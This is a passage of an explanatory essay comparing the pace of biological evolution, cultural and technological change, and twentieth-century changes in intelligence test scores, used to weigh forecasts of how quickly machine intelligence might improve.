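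The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view from the study of science. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he described the growth of knowledge as a cycle in which people face a problem, propose tentative theories, eliminate errors and arrive at a new problem. According to Popper, an amoeba goes through the same cycle but may die because of its mistakes, while a scientist can criticise a theory and reject it.

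Philosophers such as Paul Thagard have objected that scientists' guesses are not blind. A chemist who wants a better catalyst starts with substances like those that have worked before. Scientists also design hypotheses to address known difficulties, so their proposals are much better than a random sample of the possibilities, whereas mutations are not biased towards what an organism needs.

Campbell replied that the knowledge behind a good guess is the product of earlier trials. The chemist knows which substances to try because other chemists tried many that failed. Thinking through an experiment also replaces laboratory trials with mental ones that take less time and effort. He argued that once existing knowledge runs out, nobody can know which new idea is right, so any further step must be blind.

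The reply is a plausible account of where knowledge comes from, though it is hard to test, because a defender can credit any successful foresight to some earlier selection. It is much less useful for explaining the speed of progress. Suppose a thief tries the 1,000 possible combinations of a three-digit lock one after another. He will need about 500 attempts on average, while a thief who already knows two of the digits will need five or six. Both vary their guesses and keep the one that works, but the second thief opens the lock about ninety times faster, even if his knowledge came from an earlier blind search.

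Selection in science also depends on institutions that have no close equivalent in genetics. Mesoudi and colleagues point out that Polynesian sailors had detailed astronomical knowledge, but that it often applied only to particular places and was not published for open criticism. It was also easy to lose without scientific institutions, which spread only in the last few centuries. If the pace of intellectual progress depends heavily on those institutions, a change in how they work could alter it without any change in human intelligence.

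### Whether populations invent

Boyd and colleagues apply an especially strong form of the idea of selection to tools: "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." Their main example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, who survived winters at about −25°C with tailored caribou clothing, snow houses and seal-oil lamps. When ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition in the same region for two winters in the 1840s, every man died, even though the crew had the same mental abilities as the Inuit and time to use them.

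The comparison shows that local knowledge mattered, but it is an imperfect test of invention because Franklin's men were ill and there were more than a hundred of them in a region where Inuit groups were small. Their failure shows that a stranded crew could not recreate a whole way of life in two years, but it leaves open whether an individual who grew up among harpoon makers could design a good harpoon.

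The histories of particular tools are better evidence. European axes in seventeenth-century North America had heads with small, rounded backs, which made them hard to swing accurately and useless as hammers. Blacksmiths gradually made the backs heavier and flat, a change that took at least a century to arise and spread. Ships' rudders took more than five hundred years to reach their modern form. Paddles became large steering oars on each side of the ship, one of which measured 18 metres and weighed 11 tonnes. The hinged rudder later replaced these oars. The first hinged rudders steered badly because they sat in the turbulent water behind a blunt stern, and shipbuilders spent centuries altering hulls and masts to suit them.

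Small changes are a good way to improve a device that nobody understands. If a bow is fairly good but not perfect, about half of all tiny random changes will improve it. Large changes usually overshoot or spoil some other feature, so they help only if the result happens to be close to the best design. A blacksmith or bowyer who adjusts an inherited design is therefore more likely to improve it than one who starts again.

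With violins, deliberate design did worse than this kind of tinkering. Mesoudi describes a study of the openings in the front of the instrument, which changed from round holes to f-shapes between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. The new shape greatly improved the sound. The change was gradual enough to be consistent with small, accidental differences in manufacture, with makers copying the violins that sounded better. In the early nineteenth century, Félix Savart and François Chanot used the science of their day to design violins with new shapes. Both designs had poorer acoustics than the standard violin, and makers abandoned them.

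The jet engine, by contrast, was designed from physical principles. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany worked out their designs independently in the 1930s, and their engines worked. The difference is probably how well the designers understood the device. Boyd and colleagues note that only engineers have known the principles behind bows and kayaks, and only for the last two or three centuries. Their claim about populations is therefore most convincing for tools that nobody could analyse. For modern machines, it describes where the parts and knowledge come from better than it describes the act of design.

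### An experiment with a wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd and Mesoudi, published an experiment testing whether a device can improve without its users understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a movable weight, that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Moving the weights changed the wheel's speed, which depended on their distance from the hub and on the position of the wheel's centre of mass.

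The researchers arranged 140 students from universities in Lille into chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their results. In half of the 28 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

In the chains without written theories, average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the available improvement. Scores on the test of understanding hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10. Written theories made no clear difference to speed. Most theories covered one of the two factors or neither, and students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor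 better and the other worse.

A rival research group in Lyon found a weakness in the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's paper on its own study, explains that each question offered three answers (the first wheel, the second wheel or no difference) and that "no difference" was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it for a third of the questions, hiding some of what they knew. The group built a similar wheel with a steel axle, wrote longer tests without that option and added people who had never used the wheel. In the new study, understanding rose along with speed.

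The second result weakens the claim that understanding stays the same, but it doesn't show that understanding caused the wheels to improve, because students who spend five attempts on faster wheels may learn from them. The students in Lille also had useful intuitions to guide their search, even if they couldn't answer the questions. They tended to put the centre of mass at the hub or in the upper right, where it gave the wheel a better start.

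Whether selection operated in the chains depends on what counts as the population. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a critique of both studies, classes the method as a linear transmission chain. Although the students are called generations, each one except the last had exactly one successor, so none could have more descendants than another. If the students are the population, the selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and all the improvement occurred in transmission. If the arrangements of weights are the population, selection did operate, because a student could build on the better of the two inherited arrangements and drop the other.

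### The 768 generations

Yudkowsky regards natural selection and human engineering as "fundamentally different optimization processes". An optimisation process, in this sense, is anything that steers towards a small set of outcomes that score well by some standard. His comparison starts with a formula for the expected number of generations that a helpful mutation needs to spread through a whole population:

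generations ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A beneficial mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population, where N is the population size, ln is the natural logarithm, and s is the mutation's advantage in average reproductive success. For a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, that is 2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03, or about 768 generations. The chance that a new mutation of this kind spreads to everyone is about 2s, or 6%, so on average it would have to arise about seventeen times before one spread. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

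The number of years in 768 generations depends on how long each generation lasts. The table is based on assumed generation lengths of 25 years for people and two weeks for fruit flies.

| Population | Advantage | Generations | Time for people | Time for fruit flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 768 | 19,200 years | 29 years |
| 500,000 | 3% | 875 | 21,900 years | 34 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 2,303 | 57,600 years | 88 years |

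The comparison with the programmer is not quite like for like, because 768 generations is the time one mutation takes to spread, while the programmer's day is the time it takes to create a design. The American axe took a century to reach most of its possible users, and a new program may take years. Many mutations can also spread at once, so improvements in a species don't have to be 768 generations apart.

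Yudkowsky answers the point about simultaneous spread by arguing that complex mechanisms need their parts in sequence. If part B helps only animals that already have part A, selection does little to spread B until A is common, because sexual reproduction keeps separating the two. A part C that depends on both must wait until both are common. A programmer can put all three together in one attempt, even if none is useful alone. The time each part takes to spread therefore limits how fast nature can assemble interlocking parts, and this is the sound part of the comparison.

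The programmer's day also leaves out the decades of work that thousands of people put into the language, compiler and libraries the programmer uses. On Boyd and colleagues' view, most of the inventing happened in that earlier work. The two positions are compatible if one is about the accumulated stock of parts and the other is about the next step, but a forecaster who counts only the day will overestimate how much one programmer could do from scratch.

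Foresight also allows designs that natural selection rarely produces. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but they have appeared only a handful of times in living things, one of them in a molecule that helps cells to store energy. Yudkowsky explains that half a wheel is little use to an animal, so selection has no series of improvements to follow. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and correct its faults before making it. Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should generally find it easier to do what natural selection can do. That rule is less secure than the wheel example, because he acknowledges that engineers had not built a machine that fully reproduces itself, which bacteria do routinely, and Savart's violin shows that imagined corrections can be wrong.

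Yudkowsky also lists processes whose returns on effort behaved very differently, including the evolution of early humans, the improvement of computer chips and the output of scientific papers. He thinks each curve reflects the causes of its own process, and he rejects a single law of growth behind them all. On this view, calling both mutation and engineering "evolution" may be correct under a loose definition, but the shared label does not let us infer the rate of one from the rate of the other. The 768 generations follow from population size, reproductive advantage and sexual inheritance, none of which determines how long a programmer takes to write a program.

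## What changed in the industrial period: brains, test scores or shared knowledge

Machines changed enormously during the industrial period, but anyone forecasting machine intelligence needs to know how intelligence changed. "Intelligence change" can mean four things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Sense | What changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited brain traits | Genes that affect how brains grow and work | Fossil skulls, ancient and modern DNA |
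| Test performance | How successive generations score on similar questions | School and army tests since 1909 |
| Learned ways of thinking | Mental skills people acquire from others, such as reading | Studies of children, comparisons of schooled and unschooled people |
| Collective capability | What a society can do with its stored knowledge and tools | The history of technology |

Brains, test scores and shared knowledge can change separately. After a village opens its first school, the villagers may soon have higher test scores and new habits of thought while their genes stay the same. A town that gets a pharmacy can cure more diseases even if nobody there thinks differently.

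### Two million years of brains and ten generations of industry

Early members of the human genus had brains of very roughly 650 cubic centimetres about two million years ago, and the average today is about 1,350. At 25 years to a generation, this is a gain of 700 cubic centimetres in 80,000 generations. At that average rate, brains would have grown by less than a tenth of a cubic centimetre over the ten generations of the industrial period, while healthy adults often differ by more than a hundred.

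Selection can act faster than its long-run average. Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, since Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, but DNA shows recent change in more detail. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether the date at which people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how closely everyone in the sample was related. A steady trend that migration and chance don't explain is evidence of selection.

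They then added up the variants that go with higher intelligence test scores today. The average total rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years, give or take 0.12. Most of this rise came before about 2,000 years ago. The trend then faded towards zero, long before the first factories. Even at the full rate, 250 years would have added only about 0.02 standard deviations. The variants that go with greater brain volume had no detectable trend.

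In twentieth-century Iceland, selection instead worked against genetic variants associated with more schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a genetic score for schooling and compared it with the family records of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children on average and men 0.054 fewer. The main difference was that people with high scores started their families later, and the gap in the number of children came from births to very young parents.

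The effect on the next generation is the selection term of the Price equation. Dividing −0.084 by 2.84, the average number of children per woman in the sample, gives about −0.030. A mother passes on half her genes, so mothers contribute about −0.015 standard deviations per generation, or −0.0054 per decade. Fathers add −0.0033 per decade. Allowing for the longer generations of high scorers brings the total to about −0.010 per decade.

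Kong and colleagues also looked for the decline directly in people's scores by year of birth. The raw trend was too steep because people with high scores live longer and were overrepresented among the older volunteers. Among people born from 1940 on, where this bias is small, scores fell by 0.012 per decade, which agrees with the estimate from family records within the margin of error.

In a sample of 1,577 Icelanders, each standard deviation increase in the genetic score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points, so the score's decline corresponds to a loss of about 0.04 IQ points per decade. The loss would be about 0.3 points per decade if the genetic influences that the score misses declined along with it, but nobody has tested that assumption directly.

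The Icelandic pattern isn't universal. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study in which men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they had higher conscription scores. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists studies from several countries in which education was related to family size in opposite directions for men and women. Selection on these traits seems to depend on how a society arranges work, schooling and marriage, so a trend from one country can't show how selection worked across 250 years of industry.

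### What a genetic score can measure

Both the ancient and the Icelandic results depend on polygenic scores. To build one, researchers study the DNA of many thousands of living people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. To score a person, they multiply each estimate by the number of copies of that variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and add the results. The Icelandic score used about 620,000 markers, yet it explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling.

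Such a score barely helps predict an individual's IQ. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* estimates IQs for ancient people using variants that explain about 5.2% of the variation in intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a guess that ignores DNA is typically off by about that much. With the score, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.052), or 14.6 points, even for modern people like those used to estimate the variants' effects.

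Averages over thousands of people are more precise, so Kong and colleagues could detect such a small decline. But a precise average doesn't show what the score means in another era. The estimates come from people who went to modern schools, and *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* points out that genetic studies of intelligence are confounded by performance in Western education. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score also captures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. A variant that helps a child sit through lessons may have had quite different effects on a Bronze Age herder.

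Variants also have several effects at once. Akbari and colleagues found that the variants associated with higher test scores, income and schooling overlap heavily with those associated with a lower risk of diabetes. Selection may have acted on how people stored fat and made the "intelligence" variants more common as a side effect. When the researchers separated the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score, both had risen, with no significant difference between the two increases.

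Differences in ancestry can produce false trends too. In the same data, variants for height seemed to show an overwhelming trend, but it disappeared when the researchers corrected for relatedness. The schooling trend survived that correction. It also reappeared when they took the estimates from East Asian populations, and more weakly when they took them from comparisons within families. This is good evidence that selection changed the frequency of the schooling variants, but much weaker evidence that ancient people became better at reasoning.

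### A century of rising test scores

Test scores have changed far more than genes. Psychologists set the average score on a new IQ test at 100, using a sample of people at the time. Later generations usually scored higher on the same tests. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores on full test batteries rose by an average of 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or nearly 30 points in all. Gains were larger on "fluid" tests, which ask people to reason about unfamiliar patterns, than on "crystallised" tests, which ask for knowledge such as the meanings of words. The pace also varied a good deal.

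| Fluid tests | Points a year | Crystallised tests | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

Someone who measured fluid scores only between 1924 and 1935 would have expected a gain of 93 points in a century, more than twice the long-run rate. The average pace of 0.28 points a year can't have held for the whole industrial period either. If it had, the average person in the 1760s would score about 30 on current norms, far too low to run a farm. The rise must have begun later or been slower at first, or the tests must measure something narrower than the ability to manage practical life.

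The causes of the rise in test scores remain unsettled. Television and computers can't explain the fast gains of the 1920s, and scores in rural Kenya, where few people had such devices, rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998. Schooling should raise knowledge scores more than abstract reasoning scores, but reasoning scores rose more. Marriage between people from more distant places could account for at most about 3 points in fifty years. Better food and less disease are consistent with the gains among young children, though adults gained more.

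Pietschnig and Voracek attribute the general rise in scores mainly to a slower life history, in which people have fewer children, have them later and invest more in each. They attribute the differences between kinds of test to growing prosperity and to "social multipliers", meaning that people improve because those around them have improved. Their data are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because many of these conditions changed together in the same countries.

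### Falling scores within families

In several countries, scores later stopped rising or began to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Some researchers blamed genes, arguing that people with low ability were having more children and that improvements in health and schooling had hidden the effect on scores.

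Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers to test whether average scores fell because less able parents had more children, which would change the mix of families. Full brothers draw their genes from the same two parents, so younger brothers should not, on average, inherit worse genes than older ones. A decline from older to younger brothers must therefore have another cause.

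The data came from Norway's compulsory military tests, which cover most men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose up to the men born in 1975, then fell for those born later. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, describes two ways of measuring the trend within families. The simpler method found both the rise and the fall, but the fall was much smaller within families than between them. The second method also adjusted for changes in how younger brothers fare, for the tendency of exceptional scorers to have brothers with scores closer to average, and for a growing number of missing scores among men with low-scoring brothers. After these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched.

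The full match depends on the adjustments, but the fall within families appears without them, which is strong evidence against a mainly genetic explanation. This is consistent with the Icelandic study, because even its higher estimate, 0.3 points per decade, would have lowered Norwegian scores by only half a point between the men born in 1975 and those born in 1991.

A fall in scores within families could still result from a fault in the test. If a vocabulary test contains words that have gone out of use, a younger brother will do worse on it even if he is as able as his older brother. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports a sharp drop in Norwegian arithmetic and vocabulary scores from the mid-1990s, and mentions outdated words and reliance on digital calculation as possible reasons. It also cites a recent analysis that attributes much of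 the change in Norwegian scores to shifts in the tests' properties.

### What the gains measure

The same doubt applies to the long rise. Comparing generations requires measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability get equal scores whenever they take the test. Practice with multiple-choice tests can break this condition because people who have learned to guess when unsure score higher than equally able people who leave blanks. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a summary of a larger meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, reports changes of between −0.11 and +0.30 points a year for different abilities from 1909 to 2025. It warns that limited invariance restricts what anyone can conclude from these figures.

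Psychologists also disagree about whether general intelligence rose. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. Pietschnig and Voracek found the largest gains on the tests they classed as least related to *g*. But they put fluid reasoning in that group, and other psychologists have regarded pattern puzzles, which test fluid reasoning, as among the best measures of *g*. The result therefore depends partly on how one classifies the tests.

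Newer evidence also suggests that the gains were in specific skills. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects are Independent of Psychometric g*, found generational gains among older Europeans that were unrelated to changes in how strongly different abilities correlate. The gains shrank substantially after they adjusted for age and education. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, a summary for general readers, suggests that people improved at particular skills because their surroundings required them.

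### Thinking as something people learn

Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to think differently. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a villager in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child would say that both are mammals. The villager's answer reflects practical knowledge, but naming the abstract category earns more credit on the test. On this view, schools and office work encouraged a habit of classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, and that habit produced much of the rise in scores.

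The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a broader theory of how such habits arise. She calls culturally inherited mental mechanisms "cognitive gadgets" and includes among them imitation, understanding other people's thoughts and monitoring one's own. In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) accept that genetic evolution gave people larger brains, longer childhoods and better working memory. They propose that specialised mechanisms for learning from others came later, through culture, and that each child acquires them from other people.

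Their account has two kinds of selection, which work at very different speeds. In the slow kind, children learn a skill from their parents, and the skill spreads because those who have it raise more offspring. Bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, may be an example. Some mothers wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food, and their daughters learn the technique. The mothers that use sponges have more young than other mothers. In the fast kind, people compete for learners, as the toolmakers competed for apprentices.

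Birch and Heyes present the idea that imitation is a "gadget", a mental skill inherited through culture, as a plausible hypothesis that deserves testing. The main rival is gene–culture coevolution, in which a cultural practice changes which genes spread, as dairy farming favoured the gene for digesting milk. If imitation depends on genes that spread this way, ten generations of industry were too few to alter it much. If it is a gadget, a society could improve or damage it within a lifetime.

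Heyes's clearest example is reading. It is far too recent for people to have evolved genes for it, but practice at reading reorganises parts of the brain. By common estimates, about one adult in eight could read in 1820, and more than four in five can now. This large change in how people can think happened within the industrial period, but it can't continue at the same rate because the share of readers can't pass 100%.

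### The collective brain

A doctor today can usually cure bacterial pneumonia with an antibiotic, whereas a doctor in 1760 could do little for the patient. Today's doctor may be no cleverer, and she couldn't manufacture the drug herself. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, use the term "collective brain" for the network of people whose shared learning makes such advances possible. In their account, innovation depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ in what they try. Lucky accidents and new combinations of old ideas produce much of the innovation that popular history credits to genius.

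A model that Henrich published in 2004 explains why numbers might matter. Each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person alive. Most do worse than this person, but a few do better. The change in average skill is:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the typical loss in copying, and β measures how much learners' results vary. The second term is the gain from copying the best performer, which grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional one. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of about 616 people just maintains its skill. A group of 1,000 gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation, and a group of 10,000 gains about 2.8.

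Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 units to the gain. World population grew about tenfold in the industrial period, from roughly 0.8 billion to more than 8 billion, but in this formula that adds no more than growth from 1,000 to 10,000. Print, railways and the telegraph may have mattered more, because they let people learn from others they would never have met. The model assumes that learners can recognise and reach the most skilled person, which is easier for canoe-making than for medical theory.

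Evidence from small societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found no such relationship among hunter-gatherers in western North America. Population size alone is therefore a poor guide to a society's tools. The broader claim that a society's abilities depend on much more than individual ability is secure, because no single person knows how to make an antibiotic, its packaging and the refrigerator that stores it.

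### The constant-brain premise

Yudkowsky uses the contrast between brains and knowledge to argue for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines improving machines. He observes that farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental processes. A machine could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He therefore expects its growth to be "sharply above human growth curves".

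The premise holds up well for genes, since the ancient trend had faded before industry began and the Icelandic decline is small. It holds up less well for brain development. Pietschnig and Voracek cite a figure that a newborn's brain uses up to 87% of the body's energy, so better food and fewer infections may have left children with healthier brains. They also report an estimate that restrictions on lead in the United States raised IQ by 4 or 5 points. Societies did reinvest some of their wealth in brains this way, but mostly by preventing damage, so the gains stop once children are healthy.

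Cognitive gadgets such as reading and formal reasoning are a further exception. Earlier progress made them possible, and they improve how brains work without making neurons faster. Yudkowsky's premise still holds because it rules out only changes in "low-level algorithms", but individual thinking changed more than the phrase "constant brains" suggests.

If inherited brains stayed nearly the same, the industrial period can't show how fast individual minds improve. The people who developed the steam engine and the computer had much the same genes, so the progress from one to the other reflects accumulated knowledge, larger networks and better tools. It is therefore a mistake to treat that progress as 250 years of rising intelligence and use it to predict how fast machine intelligence will rise.

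If inherited ability stayed the same during the industrial period, the record also shows how much a fixed level of ability can achieve as knowledge accumulates. That is a reason to doubt that machines need superhuman minds to change the world. A system with ordinary human abilities might do a great deal if it could draw on all accumulated knowledge and share each improvement with its copies.

Industrial history can't show how much a better brain would add, because brains hardly changed during the period. Similarly, a farmer who sows the same variety of wheat every year and varies only the fertiliser can learn a lot about fertiliser, but not what a different variety would yield. The record is therefore compatible with opposite forecasts. Yudkowsky expects large gains once brains can improve too. He also describes a rival view, which he loosely attributes to Hanson, that any one mind contributes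 very little compared with a world economy of billions, so machine minds would speed up growth gradually. On a third view, each discovery is so much harder than the last that even far better minds would achieve little. To choose between these views, we need cases in which brains themselves differed. Humans and other apes are the obvious comparison, though they also differ in how much they learn from one another.

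## Why change looks faster over short periods

The industrial period can still show how fast technology changes while brains stay the same. But the measured speed depends partly on the length of the period, even when the process itself stays the same. A woman may gain half a kilogram from one morning to the next. At that pace she would gain about 180 kilograms in a year, yet she may weigh the same every January. Biologists encountered this problem when they compared fossils with living animals, and it also affects Butler's comparison of a thousand years of machines with twenty million years of conscious life.

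### Darwins and haldanes

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a common unit for rates of evolution in 1949. A darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.718, per million years:

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average measurements at the start and end, and Δt is the interval in millions of years. The formula uses logarithms, so it measures proportional change. Mice and elephants evolve at the same rate if their average lengths each increase by 1% in the same time. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 40 millidarwins, or 0.04 darwins, over intervals of 5 to 14 million years.

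The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich prefers a unit he named after Haldane. A haldane is a change in the average of one standard deviation per generation, so it measures change relative to the variation already in the population. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) gives the example of his students, who were about a centimetre taller on average than his own generation. That is 0.1 haldanes or, at 25 years to a generation, about 200 darwins, some 5,000 times Haldane's figure of 0.04 for horses. Gingerich does not claim that the students' height is evolution, since better food may explain it. Most of the gap between the two rates in darwins comes from measuring over one generation rather than over millions of years.

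### Why measured rates fall

Gingerich showed in 1983 that evolutionary rates generally fall as the measurement interval lengthens. In his later survey, rates of change over 10 to 100 generations were about 0.01 to 0.1 haldanes, while fossil rates over 100 to a million generations were between 0.000001 and 0.01 haldanes. Biologists have since found the same pattern in rates of DNA change and species formation.

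Change looks faster over short periods partly because it can reverse. If finches' beaks get deeper in dry years and shallower in wet ones, the yearly changes are large but the change over a century may be close to zero. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, includes reversals among the many causes that biologists have proposed. Millien (2007), in *Spurious or Island Effect?*, notes that rates measured over long intervals also average bursts of change with periods when little happened.

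Traits also have limits. The smallest living mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, and Gingerich thinks physiology prevents mammals from being much smaller or larger. He calculates that mammals changing in size by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, in random directions, would spread across the whole range in about 65,000 generations. Modern groups of mammals have had roughly ten million generations, so for more than 99% of that time, change in one direction had to be followed by change in the other.

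Measurement error also makes change look faster over short periods. If an archaeologist's two averages are each slightly wrong, the error in the difference between them is about the same whether the samples are a year or a millennium apart. Dividing that error by one year instead of a thousand makes the error in the rate a thousand times larger.

To separate these possibilities, researchers plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval and measure the slope.

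| Process | Typical change over an interval t | Measured rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change in one direction | Proportional to t | The same at every interval | 0 |
| Random walk with no trend | Proportional to √t | Proportional to 1/√t | −0.5 |
| No lasting change, or error alone | The same at every interval | Proportional to 1/t | −1 |

Suppose the average length of a stone point follows a random walk, with an equal chance of rising or falling by 1 mm each year. After 100 years it will typically be about 10 mm from where it started, a net rate of 0.1 mm a year. After 10,000 years it will typically be about 100 mm away, or 0.01 mm a year. The interval is a hundred times longer and the rate ten times lower, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot of rate against interval. If the points never change but the measured difference is wrong by 0.5 mm, the apparent rate is 0.5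 mm a year over one year and 0.005 mm a year over a century, which gives a slope of −1.

### Noise or biology

O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that error produces nearly all of the pattern. They fitted this equation to five published data sets on body size, DNA, the formation of species and extinction:

rate = h/t + mt + b

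The term h/t represents error that doesn't depend on time, b is a constant underlying rate, and mt allows the rate to rise or fall steadily with the length of the interval. In all five data sets, the best fit included a positive h, and h/t dominated at short intervals. A control simulation in which species branched at a constant rate, with no error, gave a flat fitted line.

They also separated each rate into an amount of change and a time, shuffled the amounts at random and recalculated the rates. In the largest data set, 5,886 observations of vertebrate body size, the equation explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates when they fitted it to the real data, and an average of 85.6% when they fitted it to shuffled data. Swapping the amount of change in water fleas over one summer with the amount in dinosaurs over 98 million years would make almost no difference to the fit. For the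 DNA rates, however, the equation explained substantially less when fitted to shuffled data.

The shuffling shows that the amount of change in these animals depended little on the time elapsed, but it doesn't show that measurement error is the reason. If body sizes fluctuate around a fixed average, shuffling would leave the pattern intact even with perfect measurements, because the amount of change would still be unrelated to time. O'Meara and Beaulieu found that rates measured over the same interval varied a great deal, but they acknowledge that this variation includes both error and natural differences.

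De Lisle and Svensson's *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (2025) agrees that little can be concluded from a falling rate alone, but shows that it can arise without any error. In their simulations, drift gave a slope of −0.5, and strong selection towards a fixed best size could give −1. They also examined changes that took less than one generation, mostly in long-lived fish. Evolution between generations can't have caused these changes, yet the slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1.

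In *Three modes of evolution?*, Hansen (2024) defends a more biological reading. He points out that changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and that the slope moves towards −0.5 over still longer spans. He argues that simple models can't easily explain this shift and that evolution works in distinct ways at different timescales. His proposal predicts slopes near 0, −1 and −0.5 as the interval lengthens, but De Lisle and Svensson found −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23 when they tested it on 5,392 records of vertebrate body size. Body size did begin to accumulate lasting change over the longest spans, so the record isn't all noise.

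Whichever explanation is right, nobody can safely compare rates measured over short intervals with rates measured over long ones. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the amount of change against time. O'Meara and Beaulieu prefer windows of equal length. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used rolling 100-year windows and did not find the highest rate in the present.

### Artefacts and animals at equal intervals

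In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault applied the same reasoning to technology. He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts and compared them with 503 rates for animals from earlier studies. The artefacts came mostly from North America and included stone points, cooking pots, clay pipes, longhouses, glass beads and window panes. He used only simple dimensions, such as the width of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall. For the animals, he left out laboratory studies and populations that people had disturbed.

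The average rate of change, uncorrected for time interval, was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. These averages are not a fair comparison because the two collections covered different intervals. The fastest-changing artefacts were iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, at up to 614,969 darwins, about twice the highest rate for an animal.

Perreault therefore used a linear mixed model, which fits one line to the artefacts and another to the animals on the log-log plot. Each series of measurements can sit somewhat above or below its line, so a study with 77 rates does not count as 77 separate pieces of evidence. The slope was −0.599 for artefacts and about −0.793 for animals.

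| Interval | Technologies | Typical change | Animals | Typical change | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins | 1% | 76,104 darwins | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins | 2.2% | 14,707 darwins | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins | 42% | 61 darwins | 6% | 5.7 |

Technology changes faster than animals at equal intervals, and the gap grows as the interval lengthens. The result for 1,000 years is more convincing. A 2% error in the difference between two averages would by itself produce about 20,000 darwins over one year, nearly all of the typical rate for technologies. Over 1,000 years, the same error would produce only 20 darwins.

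Perreault also notes that some short-term changes in animals may not have been genetic. Animals can grow differently in a good year without evolving, which would inflate their rates over short intervals and make the line relating their rates to interval length too steep. The gap between artefacts and animals widened when he removed the fossils, so the long fossil intervals did not cause it.

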